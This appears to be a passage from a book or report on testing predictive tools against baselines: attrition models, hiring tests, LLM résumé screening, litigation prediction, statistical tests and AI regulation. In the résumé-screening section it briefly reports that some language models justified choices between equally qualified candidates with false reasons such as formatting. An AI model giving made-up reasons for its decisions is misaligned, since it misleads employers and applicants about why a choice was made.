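Companies rarely release personnel records, so many researchers work with a public dataset from IBM. The tidymodels documentation page *Job attrition* quotes IBM's description of it as "a fictional data set created by IBM data scientists". It covers 1,470 invented employees, of whom 237 have left, so predicting that everyone stays is right for 1,233 of them, or 83.9%. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on machine-learning tools for human resources departments, still uses it as one of its datasets.

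Guerranti and Dimitri (2022), in *A Comparison of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Employee Attrition*, tested six models on it, and Ma and colleagues tested seven standard ones. Ma and colleagues report "weighted recall", the average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the base rate, which equals accuracy. The table gives all six of Guerranti and Dimitri's results and four of Ma and colleagues' seven.

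| Model | Study | Accuracy | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Guerranti and Dimitri | 88.0% | 25% |
| Neural network | Guerranti and Dimitri | 84.8% | 5% |
| Classification tree | Guerranti and Dimitri | 84.3% | 3% |
| Random forest | Guerranti and Dimitri | 82.9% | −6% |
| Combination of models | Guerranti and Dimitri | 79.3% | −29% |
| Naive Bayes | Guerranti and Dimitri | 67.8% | −100% |
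| Support vector machine | Ma and colleagues | 83% | −6% |
| Random forest | Ma and colleagues | 80% | −25% |
| Logistic regression | Ma and colleagues | 76% | −50% |
| Nearest neighbors | Ma and colleagues | 66% | −113% |

Only one of the ten clearly beats "everyone stays", and none of the three models missing from the table does. Logistic regression scored 88% in one study and 76% in the other, partly because Ma and colleagues balanced their training data. They had 190 leavers and 986 stayers to train on, so they generated artificial leavers until the numbers were equal. The model then predicted the rarer outcome too often, as did the balanced models of the European Court of Human Rights. Ma and colleagues left the test set at its real proportions, which keeps the comparison fair. Researchers who balance the data before splitting it put artificial leavers into the test set as well. The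 baseline then falls to 50%, and the model may score well because it has trained on near-copies of the test cases.

The paper's 88% accuracy is inconsistent with its reported F1 score of 0.31, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. If 16% of cases are leavers and the model is wrong on 12%, it must have identified at least a quarter of the leavers, which gives an F1 score of at least about 0.40. The model's AUROC of 0.85 is better evidence that it can distinguish leavers from stayers.

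In IBM's data, 127 of the 416 employees who work overtime leave, compared with 110 of the other 1,054. A simple baseline that flags everyone who works overtime catches 54% of the leavers, with an accuracy of 73% and an AUROC of 0.65. Logistic regression ranks people much better than that, but it is only four percentage points more accurate than predicting that everyone stays.

Ma and colleagues' main result is for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model that they trained further on the same records. They report a precision (PPV) of 0.91, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.92, labeled as weighted averages. A weighted recall of 0.94 would mean 94% accuracy, far above the baseline. But on their test set of 247 stayers and 47 leavers, any model with 94% accuracy has a weighted precision of at least 0.93, so the label must be wrong. If the figures describe stayers only, the model's accuracy was about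 87%. If they are plain averages of the figures for stayers and leavers, it was about 96%. The dataset may also have been in GPT-3.5's original training data, since it had been on the web for years.

A model with lower accuracy can be a bigger improvement over the baseline. *Integrating SAINT with Tree-Based Models* (Derrazi and Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) used a different public dataset of 74,498 employees, 47.5% of whom had left. Its best model, which used boosted trees, was right on 11,322 of 14,900 test cases, or 76%. Predicting that everyone stays would be 52.5% accurate, so the model removed about half of the baseline's error. The logistic regression on IBM's data was 88% accurate but removed a quarter of the baseline's error. Both models had an AUROC of 0.85.

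### Leavers at an Italian company

*Predicting employee attrition and explaining its determinants* (Manafi Varkiani, Pattarin and colleagues, 2025) uses real records from a large Italian financial company. Of 5,767 employees, 309 had resigned, so predicting that everyone would stay is 94.6% accurate. Naive Bayes, logistic regression and a single decision tree had accuracies between 69% and 82%. A random forest was 94.7% accurate when tested on 20% of the data and 95.9% accurate when tested on 30%. The researchers chose the version with 94.7% accuracy, which is almost exactly the baseline.

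Yet that model looks very useful. The paper reports a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 100%, which fit the model's accuracy only if "sensitivity" refers to stayers. The random forest therefore flagged all of the roughly 62 leavers in the test set, along with about 61 of the 1,091 stayers. About half of the people it flagged had resigned, compared with one in 19 overall. Predicting that everyone stays would produce about as many errors but identify none of the leavers.

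The random forest's AUROC of 0.999 is probably too good to be true, though. No other model exceeded 0.872. The records of people who stayed dated from January 2012 to June 2019, and the resignations from the beginning of 2019 onward. A model could separate the two groups by anything that changed over those years, such as pay, and the two most important variables in the random forest were the logarithms of the performance premium and the salary. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess the effect of time. They did avoid another leak by dropping variables, such as education, that the company deletes when people leave, because a missing entry would have revealed who had left.

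*How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks*, from the Society for Human Resource Management, describes a commercial tool that compares everyone who left in the past 12 months with everyone who stayed. The comparison may explain why people left, but a company still has to test whether the resulting profile predicts which current employees will leave.

### From a correlation to a success rate

Hiring tools are usually rated by their *validity* rather than their accuracy. Psychologists measure a test's validity as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A validity of 0.3 is respectable for a hiring test, but an employer can't tell from that number alone how many good hires to expect.

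In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that convert a hiring test's validity, the correlation between its scores and job performance, into the share of hires who will do well. The tables also require the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who would do well in the job, and the share of applicants the employer hires. The method assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve and that the employer hires the highest scorers.

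When half of the applicants are suitable and the employer hires half, the calculation reduces to a short formula for validity r:

success rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

With r = 0.3, that is 0.5 + 0.305/3.142, or 59.7%. Out of 100 applicants, an employer picking at random would hire 25 suitable people and 25 unsuitable ones. With the test, it hires about 30 suitable people and 20 unsuitable ones, and turns away the other 20 suitable applicants. The success rates for other mixes at the same validity are as follows.

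| Applicants who are suitable | Employer hires 90% | Employer hires 50% | Employer hires 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 27% | 37% |
| 50% | 52% | 60% | 71% |
| 80% | 82% | 87% | 92% |

An employer that hires nearly everyone who applies gains almost nothing from the test, however valid it is. When the employer can be selective, the same test raises the success rate from 50% to 71%. When 80% of applicants are suitable, there is less room for improvement, but hiring only the top tenth still cuts the share of bad hires from 20% to 8%.

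A vendor that advertised the 92% success rate in the bottom row would be quoting mostly the base rate. But judging the test by its accuracy would make it look worse than it is. If 80% of applicants are suitable and the employer hires the top half, only 57% of its decisions are correct, counting both suitable applicants hired and unsuitable ones rejected. Calling everyone suitable would be 80% accurate, but it would not help an employer with a limited number of jobs choose whom to hire.

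The best current estimates of validity are lower than those psychologists relied on for decades. A widely cited 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave a validity of 0.51 for both tests of general mental ability and structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and the same scoring. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues reanalyzed the evidence and estimated 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples, 0.31 for mental ability tests and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. A 2024 review by Sackett and others of studies from this century estimated 0.22 for mental ability tests. If half of applicants are suitable and half are hired, the expected success rate among those hired is 67% at a validity of 0.51 and 57% at 0.22. It is about 64% for a structured interview at 0.42 and 56% for an unstructured one at 0.19.

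These are the baselines for an AI hiring tool. A tool with a reported validity of 0.3 predicts better than a casual conversation but worse than a well-run interview.

### The applicants nobody hired

The estimates fell largely because Sackett and colleagues disagreed with earlier reviewers about how to handle missing outcomes. An employer knows how well people perform only if it hired them, much as a court knows about reoffending only among the defendants it released. If the employer hired people on their test scores, they all scored fairly high, and a correlation is weaker in a group with little variation. Suppose the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.3 among all applicants. It is then about 0.19 among the top half of scorers and about 0.13 among the top tenth.

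Researchers can correct for this if they know how much the scores varied among all applicants. But many validity studies test current employees whom the employer chose by other means, so their scores may vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had inflated their estimates by applying large corrections to such studies.

For a yes-or-no prediction, the missing outcomes also change the base rate. If half of all applicants are suitable and the employer hires the top tenth on a test with validity 0.3, 71% of those hired do well. On these employees' records, predicting that everyone will do well is 71% accurate, so a tool with 75% accuracy makes only about 14% fewer errors. The 75% was measured on people who had already passed the first test, and it may not hold for the whole pool of applicants, on whom the tool would be used. The records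 also omit the suitable people whom the employer rejected, so no accuracy figure based on them can count those mistakes.

Some evaluations avoid the problem by checking whether the tool agrees with recruiters or picks people the company hired. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) object in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that recruiters make bad and biased choices too. As with triage nurses, a tool scored on agreement with recruiters can never outscore them.

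### Which résumé is better?

Castleman and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which the better one was known in advance. They used language models to list the required and preferred qualifications in 186 job descriptions and to write a résumé for each job with every required qualification. They then made a stronger version by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and a weaker version by removing the same number of required ones. Nine language models saw pairs of these résumés in random order and chose the better candidate or declined to choose. The scores are averages over résumés written by two different models.

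| Model | Right when résumés differ by one qualification | Right when they differ by three | Share of all errors that were refusals to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 94% |

Castleman and colleagues compare these scores with 50%, the score expected from picking a résumé at random without ever refusing. Llama 3.3 70B scored below that when the résumés differed by one qualification. But most of its errors were refusals, so it probably chose the weaker résumé in only about 3% of those pairs, compared with half for random choice. An employer that sends refusals to a recruiter would much prefer the model to random choice. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, is more worrying because it chose the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors.

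A coin toss is also a weak baseline for this task, because the stronger résumé mentions everything the weaker one does and at least one more qualification from the job description. Counting matching keywords, as many older screening systems do, might score close to 100% on such pairs. Including keyword counting as a baseline would make the test more informative.

When the two candidates were equally qualified, the right answer was to decline to choose. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 did so 98% of the time, GPT-4o mini 72% and Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. Some models justified a choice with false reasons, such as better formatting. When the résumés signaled race and gender openly, for example through an award from a professional association, models preferred the white man in 14% of equal pairs, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

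With real résumés, anonymized and taken from a Reddit forum, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. GPT-5 dropped from 94% to 87% for software engineers, and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger and newer ones did better in this test, so current models would probably score higher.

Even a perfect score would only show that a model can match candidates to a job description. The "better" candidate is the one with more of the listed qualifications, and nobody knows whether that person would do the job better. Some listed qualifications predict performance poorly. For example, Sackett and colleagues estimate the validity of years of job experience at 0.07.

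### When algorithms choose whom to interview

An experiment can get around the missing outcomes by interviewing people whom the usual process would have rejected. The economist Bo Cowgill did this with applicants for software jobs. An algorithm picked promising candidates. A random subset of them got an interview automatically, and human screeners decided about the rest. Candidates whom the algorithm picked but the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely than the screeners' own choices to pass a face-to-face interview and get an offer. The interviewers didn't know how the candidates had been chosen. The algorithm's candidates were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and were more productive once hired.

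The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test graded applicants by color, and managers could overrule it. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired people who left sooner, so on average their judgment did not add information that the test lacked. This evidence is weaker than Cowgill's because the companies introduced the test at different times and places rather than at random. Still, both studies compare a hiring tool with the status quo on an outcome employers care about, without relying on an accuracy figure.

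### What vendors publish and what psychologists ask for

Buyers of hiring software rarely get this kind of evidence. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose language models without modifying them, and say it is unclear whether AI companies offer any guarantee of validity that an outsider could check. They add that customers can't meaningfully judge a tool's reliability without minimum standards or open test data. Their method lets an employer generate new test pairs from its job postings, which would at least identify a model that can't recognize the better-qualified applicant.

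In 2023 the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the American professional body for psychologists who study work, published guidance on AI-based hiring assessments. It recommends that scores be fair, accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome, and stay consistent when someone retakes the assessment. It also asks developers to document each step so that an auditor can check it. In its older principles for hiring tests, the society calls for reporting validity both before and after any statistical correction. A buyer could then see how much of a figure like 0.51 came from the data and how much from an assumption about applicants who weren't hired.

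## Choosing and reporting the baseline

In most of the examples so far, a reader could work out the baseline only from counts that the researchers had published for another purpose. Anyone who has the test cases, such as a developer, buyer or journal reviewer, can calculate it directly. The steps below are in the order a tester needs them.

### Scoring the baselines

A tester starts with two base rates, the one in the test set and the one expected where the tool will be used. If they differ, the tester should find out why. Researchers may have balanced the test set, left out hard cases or, as with ProPublica's file, kept too many cases of one kind by mistake.

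The tester then scores four baselines on the same cases as the model. The majority-class baseline should always predict the most common outcome in the training data, because a forecaster would not know the mix of outcomes in the test cases in advance.

A group-rate model gives each case the past rate of its group, such as the article of the Convention or the parolee's age band. It rarely changes a yes-or-no prediction when the outcome is uncommon, so the Brier score is a better test of it than accuracy. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the opening section's invented example include a group of 200 with a 20% base rate, while the other 800 have a rate of 7.5%. Giving each case its group's rate produces a Brier score of 0.0875, compared with 0.0900 for giving every case 10%. Against this stronger baseline, the Brier skill score of the model being tested falls from 17% to 14%. Its accuracy lead doesn't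 change, because neither group's rate is above 50%.

Someone who knows the job should choose two or three facts for the simple rule before seeing any test results, and then fit the rule on the training data. Tuning the rule on the test cases, as Katz and his coauthors did with their null model, is a less serious mistake than choosing a weak baseline, but it still makes the comparison harder to interpret.

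The people who currently make the decisions are the hardest baseline to score. Their decisions need to be recorded before they see the tool's output. If the study also treats those decisions as the correct answers, as most triage studies do, the tester needs a separate outcome to judge both them and the tool.

Beside each accuracy figure, the report should give the share of the baseline's error that the model removes. For the invented model, that share is 10% against always answering "no", 2% against the one-fact rule and −2% against the staff, whose error is lower than the model's.

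Some researchers already publish a baseline with their accuracy. Katz and colleagues compared crowd predictions with the rule "always guess reverse", which was right for 64.6% of the cases in their sample. The best crowd was right for 80%, so it made about 44% fewer errors than the rule. The researchers also reported that the court had reversed in 63% of cases over 35 terms, which shows that their sample was not unusual.

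### Testing whether the gap is luck

*McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the cases on which two predictors disagree, as the earlier comparison of the Stiglitz model with "always reverse" did. Suppose an older tool had classified 890 of the invented model's 1,000 cases correctly.

| | Older tool right | Older tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 885 | 25 | 910 |
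| Model wrong | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

The predictors disagree on 30 cases, and the model is right in 25 of them. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss. With b and c as the two kinds of disagreement, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 5)² / 30 = 13.3.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a split this lopsided would occur about once in 3,000 tries. The 95% interval for the model's lead, calculated with the same method as for the Supreme Court, is 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points.

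This test also requires the number of cases on which the tools disagreed, which researchers leave out when they publish only the two accuracy figures. If the tools had disagreed on 180 cases, with the model right in 100 and the older tool right in 80, their accuracies would still be 91.0% and 89.0%. But the statistic would be 400/180, or 2.2, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in seven.

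A model disagrees with a rule that always predicts "no" only on the cases the model flags. The hypothetical model's 60 flags were right 35 times and wrong 25 times, which gives a statistic of 1.7. Its one-point lead over the rule could easily be luck.

With fewer than about 25 disagreements, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability directly instead of using the formula. The test also treats cases as independent, but nine votes in one Supreme Court case or hourly alerts about one patient are not. In a very large test set, even a trivial lead will pass the test, so the share of error removed still matters.

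### Recalculating for the place of use

The tester should also recalculate PPV for the base rate expected in use. If sensitivity and specificity hold steady, it is

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

If an agency expects the outcome in 4% of its own cases, the invented model's PPV there is 0.0140 / (0.0140 + 0.0267), or 34%, down from 58% in the test. About two in three flags would be wrong. This is an estimate to check against local cases, because sensitivity and specificity may change between settings. Epic's sepsis model, for example, ranked patients less accurately at the hospitals with the most sepsis.

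### When a less accurate tool helps

Accuracy weights missed cases and false alarms equally, so a sepsis alert or a violence score can be less accurate than always guessing the same outcome and still help. *Net benefit* accounts for the difference in harm between the two errors.

It starts with a *threshold probability*, the risk at which a decision-maker would be indifferent between acting and not acting. A nurse who is willing to check nine healthy patients to find one with sepsis has a threshold of 10%. In general, if acting on a real positive is worth B and acting on a negative costs C, acting breaks even at the risk t for which C / B = t / (1 − t). False alarms can therefore be converted into the same units as correct flags:

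net benefit = (correct flags / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t),

where N is the number of cases. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method to medicine in 2006. The philosopher C. S. Peirce had proposed a very similar calculation in 1884, in reply to Finley's tornado forecasts.

The method includes two baselines. Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero. Acting on everyone catches every positive but raises a false alarm for every negative. A *decision curve* plots the net benefit of the model and both baselines over a range of thresholds.

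The invented model's scores split the 1,000 cases into a top group of 60 with 35 positives, a middle group of 340 with 45, and a bottom group of 600 with 20. At a threshold of 10%, the agency would act on the top and middle groups, whose positive rates are 58% and 13%, and make 80 correct flags and 320 false alarms. The net benefit is 0.080 − 0.320 × (1/9), or 0.044, which is equivalent to finding 44 positives in 1,000 cases with no false alarms. Acting on everyone has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900 × (1/9), or zero.

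Here is the net benefit per 1,000 cases at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Model | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| 5% | 63 | 53 | 0 |
| 10% | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 29 | −125 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | −800 | 0 |

At the 10% threshold, the model's flags are only 66% accurate, 24 points worse than always saying "no", but the model is clearly the best of the three options. At 2% it is no use, because even its lowest-risk group is risky enough to act on. In the bottom row, the threshold treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and the model's net benefit is 10 in 1,000, which matches its one-point lead in accuracy. When positives are the minority, comparing a model's accuracy with the majority-class baseline amounts to assuming that threshold.

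The current decision-makers can be scored on the same scale. The staff in the example flagged 80 cases, 46 of them correctly, which scores 42 per 1,000 at a 10% threshold, slightly less than the model. At a 20% threshold, the staff score 38 and the model 29. Which is better therefore depends on how bad a missed case is, although the staff might have flagged more people if they had known the threshold was 10%.

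When a tool only produces flags, acting on them beats acting on no one if their PPV is above the threshold, and beats acting on everyone if the outcome rate among unflagged cases is below it. For COMPAS's violence score, the rates were 20% among flagged cases and 8% among unflagged ones, so it can help with decisions whose threshold is between those figures. That might include an extra phone call from a supervising officer, but hardly a stay in jail. Finley's warnings were useful for thresholds between about 1% and 28%. The first Epic sepsis model, in its strictest test, had a rate of about 5% in both groups, so a hospital would gain from it at practically no threshold.

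Net benefit assumes that acting on a true positive does some good, which only a trial can establish, and it gives every positive case the same value. A vendor could also choose the threshold that makes its product look best, so the people who bear the consequences should agree on a range of thresholds before anyone plots the net benefit curve.

### A litigation predictor that claims 85%

Pre/Dicta, a New York company, sells predictions of how US federal judges will rule. Its first product covered motions to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the judge to throw out a lawsuit early, often because the alleged facts would not support a legal claim even if they were all true. LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022) reported the 86.7% claim at launch. Pre/Dicta (2023) advertised 85% for motions to dismiss across all 94 federal district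 courts, and LawNext's *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025) gave the same figure.

The product needs little more than a docket number. It looks at the parties, the law firms and the judge's biography, including education, net worth and political affiliation. The blog Dewey B Strategic says the company trained the product on more than 50,000 federal motions and that the product doesn't read the complaint.

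The majority-class baseline depends on how often judges grant motions to dismiss. Federal court officials gave the Senate Judiciary Committee counts of these motions in December 2009. In the four months before a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that raised the standard for complaints, parties filed 24,653 and judges granted 9,433, or 38%. In the four months after a second such ruling in 2009, judges granted 11,632 of 30,591, also 38%.

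The 38% is the share of all filed motions that were decided in the defendant's favor. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, judges never rule on a significant number of motions, often because the case settles first. A test of predicted rulings has to leave those out, and the grant rate among motions with rulings must be higher than 38%. For several possible grant rates, the next table shows how the claim would look and what share of filed motions would have had no ruling, given the official counts.

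| Rulings that grant the motion | Filed motions with no ruling | Majority-class baseline | Share of error removed at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| 50% | 24% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 37% | 60% | 63% |
| 75% | 49% | 75% | 40% |
| 85% | 55% | 85% | 0% |

An accuracy of 85% removes at most 70% of the error of the constant guess. It would remove none if 85% of rulings were grants, but then judges would have left more than half of all motions undecided. So if the claim is true, the predictor probably beats the constant guess by a useful margin, but nobody outside the company can say how large that margin is.

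The base rate also depends on what counts as "granted". Cecil, Cort and colleagues (2011), in *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal*, examined the orders themselves for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. In the first half of 2010, 35% of orders granted the motion but let the plaintiff amend at least some of the claims, up from 21% in the same months of 2006. Counting those orders as grants rather than denials raises the grant rate by up to 35 points, so an advertised accuracy means little without the definition of "granted" used to calculate it.

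A tougher baseline is each judge's usual ruling in that type of case, which rival products already supply. Dan Rabinowitz, Pre/Dicta's chief executive, gave the example of a judge who had denied motions to dismiss in 99% of securities cases. Always guessing "denied" in those cases would be 99% accurate. Rabinowitz said his product could explain the other 1%, but LawNext does not compare the product's accuracy with that of guessing the judge's usual ruling. He also said that accuracy drops by only three points for brand-new judges. If so, a judge's record adds little to the other inputs, and a rule based on the type of case and the parties might be nearly as accurate as the product.

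Rabinowitz called even the lower figure "beyond the capability of any attorney", which is a claim about the status quo baseline. Neither LawNext article describes a test of attorneys, gives the number, dates or grant rate of the test motions, or explains whether the figure covers every motion or only the confident predictions. Pre/Dicta described its 86% accuracy as "verified" in a release, and Rabinowitz declined to reveal the full list of factors. None of this is evidence that the figure is wrong.

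A law firm could test the product itself, because docket numbers and rulings are public. It would record the product's predictions for pending motions, wait for the rulings, and compare the product's accuracy with that of its own lawyers' guesses and of a rule that always predicts the judge's usual ruling. Suppose the product and the rule disagree on 20% of motions, and the product is right in three-quarters of those cases. The product's accuracy would then be ten percentage points higher, and the firm would need about 155 rulings for an 80% chance of a significant result on McNemar's test.

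Academic work on lawsuits gives a fuller account. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) forecast whether 102,721 US civil cases would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. They updated the forecast at each filing, using only the record up to that point. On later cases, 61% of the forecasts were right. Losses were the most common outcome, at 44% of all cases, so the model made roughly 30% fewer errors than always predicting a loss would. The comparison is rough because the 44% is a share of cases and the 61% is a share of forecasts, so cases with many filings count more toward the 61%.

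Pre/Dicta's 85% isn't comparable with Lera and colleagues' 61%, because Pre/Dicta predicts a single ruling and their model predicts which of three ways a whole lawsuit will end. When their model gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, so a vendor with the same model could advertise either that figure or 61%. The strongest signal was how similar earlier cases had ended, with similarity judged from the full text of the filings, a kind of information Pre/Dicta says it doesn't use. Adding information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers helped mainly in cases that were already predictable.

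### What reporting standards ask for

Checklists for reporting predictive models differ on baselines. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2024, has 27 items for studies of medical prediction models. Researchers must report confidence intervals and the numbers of patients and outcome events, from which a reader can calculate the base rate. Those who balanced their data must explain why and describe any later correction of the probabilities. The checklist includes clinical utility, with measures such as net benefit, as one kind of performance to consider. No item requires researchers to report the score of a constant guess or a simple rule.

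In 2024, a group led by Sayash Kapoor published REFORMS, a 32-question checklist for any science that uses machine learning. It asks researchers to justify their baselines as appropriate and to report the uncertainty in their results. Researchers still choose the baseline themselves, so a paper could satisfy the checklist with a weak one and a paragraph defending it.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a review that tested 32 measures, recommends reporting the AUROC, a plot of predicted against actual risk, the spread of predictions for each outcome, and net benefit with a decision curve. A decision curve automatically includes its two baselines, but it includes clinicians or a simple rule only if the researcher adds them.

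Compliance with reporting guidelines has been poor. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 studies that used machine learning to build medical prediction models against the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. The median study met 39% of the applicable items, and only about 6% of studies fully reported how well the model predicted. They didn't count how many studies gave a majority-class score.

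### Accuracy claims under US consumer law

Vendors don't have to follow scientific checklists, but in the US they must follow advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, took action in April 2025 against Workado, whose software estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado advertised 98% accuracy on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC said that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, and alleged that the company had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing.

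If AI wrote half the texts in that test, a coin toss would have scored 50%, and the detector made about 6% fewer errors than that. If AI wrote 55% of them, always answering "AI" would have been more accurate than the detector.

The commission approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about how well such a product works unless the claims are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the order, according to the FTC. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require information about how the company trained and tested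 the model.

The Workado case concerned a gap between the examples used in testing and those customers would bring, not a figure that was correct but uninformative. The vendor of an attrition tool that is 95% accurate where 95% of employees stay would have evidence for its claim. A regulator would have to argue that omitting the baseline misleads customers, and the Workado order does not address that question.

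### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further. *Article 15* requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to declare, in the instructions that come with each system, its levels of accuracy and the measures used. The systems must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. Under *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

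Neither text mentions a base rate or a baseline. A supplier of a violence score could declare 89% accuracy, which COMPAS reaches when it predicts no violent arrest for almost everyone. The "state of the art" implies a comparison with other systems, which may be no better than a constant guess. The instructions also go to the organization that uses the system, so a defendant or a job applicant may never see the accuracy figure.

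Technical standards may provide more detail. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, points to a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. If the final standard called for baselines, many suppliers would probably report them, because following an official EU standard is a recognized way to show compliance.

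Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed rules due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2, 2026.

| Use | High-risk? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the risk that a person will reoffend, for police, probation, prisons or criminal courts | Yes, Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
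| Ranking, scoring or screening job applicants | Yes, Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Emergency patient triage | Yes, Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Helping a judge apply the law to the facts of a case | Yes, Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| Sepsis alerts | Yes, if the law on medical devices requires an outside assessment | August 2, 2028 |
| Predicting who will quit | Probably, if it affects promotion, pay or dismissal | December 2, 2027 |
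| Forecasting a ruling for one side's lawyers | Probably not | |

The entries for reoffending and hiring follow examples in the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* and *Employment*, and triage appears in the text of Annex III on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The entry on quitting is an inference from the Annex's coverage of decisions about working conditions. The court examples in the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* are all systems that help judges or court staff. A program that recommends whether a court should admit a claim counts as high-risk, even if staff review its advice.

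The category also covers alternative dispute resolution, so a European version of Pre/Dicta might have to declare its accuracy if it were sold for setting expectations during settlement talks. LawNext reports that mediators use the product this way. Pre/Dicta is sold to litigants, and that use alone would seem to fall outside the category.

Many tools now in use will not have to meet these rules by the dates in the table. A system already on the market when its rules start to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes, so a court could rely on an older risk score until then without receiving a declared accuracy figure for it.

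## Testing on later cases

A model can beat every baseline and still disappoint its users if its test cases come from the same years as its training cases. Researchers often set aside a random fifth of their records for testing. This *random split* measures how well the model predicts other cases from the same years, but its users will apply it to later cases.

Suppose a court rules on 40 complaints about one overcrowded prison in a single year. A random split puts about 32 of them in the training set and eight in the test set. The model can get those eight right by learning the prison's name, which won't help with next year's complaints about other prisons.

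Changes in the law cause similar problems. If a new ruling makes claims harder to win, a random split lets the model train on some cases decided after the ruling and then tests it on others from the same months. The model also learns the new base rate, which nobody forecasting before the ruling could have known. The Groningen program for the European Court of Human Rights, for example, was less accurate when tested on later judgments than when the years were mixed.

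Records can also change after the event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) mention in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A model that forecasts from Enron's 1999 accounts may therefore use numbers revised in 2002. The parole contest's variables, averaged over three years of supervision, had the same flaw. Splitting the data by date doesn't fix this, because the later figure is in the row for the earlier year. The tester needs a copy of the records as they stood on the day of the prediction.

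### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses the moment of prediction and the outcome, such as the day a prisoner is released and whether police arrest that person again within two years. Every input must have existed at that moment, with the same value. If the moment is a patient's arrival at the hospital, an order for antibiotics three hours later is not a valid input. For this reason, Kamran and colleagues excluded sepsis scores from after the first order.

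The data then needs to be split by date, with a gap between the training and test cases as long as the outcome takes to appear. Here is a schedule for predicting rearrest within two years and testing on people released in 2016.

| Step | People released in | Outcomes complete by |
|---|---|---|
| Fit several versions of the model | 2004–2010 | End of 2012 |
| Choose the best version | 2013 | End of 2015 |
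| Refit that version | 2004–2013 | End of 2015 |
| Score it once | 2016 | End of 2018 |

The training data leaves out everyone released in 2014 and 2015 because, at the start of 2016, nobody knew which of them would go two years without an arrest. A model trained on their full outcomes would be using arrests from 2016 and 2017, when some of the test group's arrests also took place. Keeping only those already arrested would inflate the base rate, as it did in ProPublica's file.

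The tester chooses among versions using the 2013 group because choosing on the 2016 group would favor whichever version happened to suit that year. The baselines, meaning the base rate and any simple rule, also need to come from the 2004–2013 releases. If a disappointing score leads the tester to change the model, the 2016 group has become tuning data, and the new version needs to be tested on another year's cases.

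The report should give a confidence interval with the score, but an interval from one year's cases is a poor guide to how much results vary between years. To measure that variation, the tester moves every date forward a year and repeats the test, as Katz and his coauthors did for two centuries of Supreme Court terms.

### When the base rate falls

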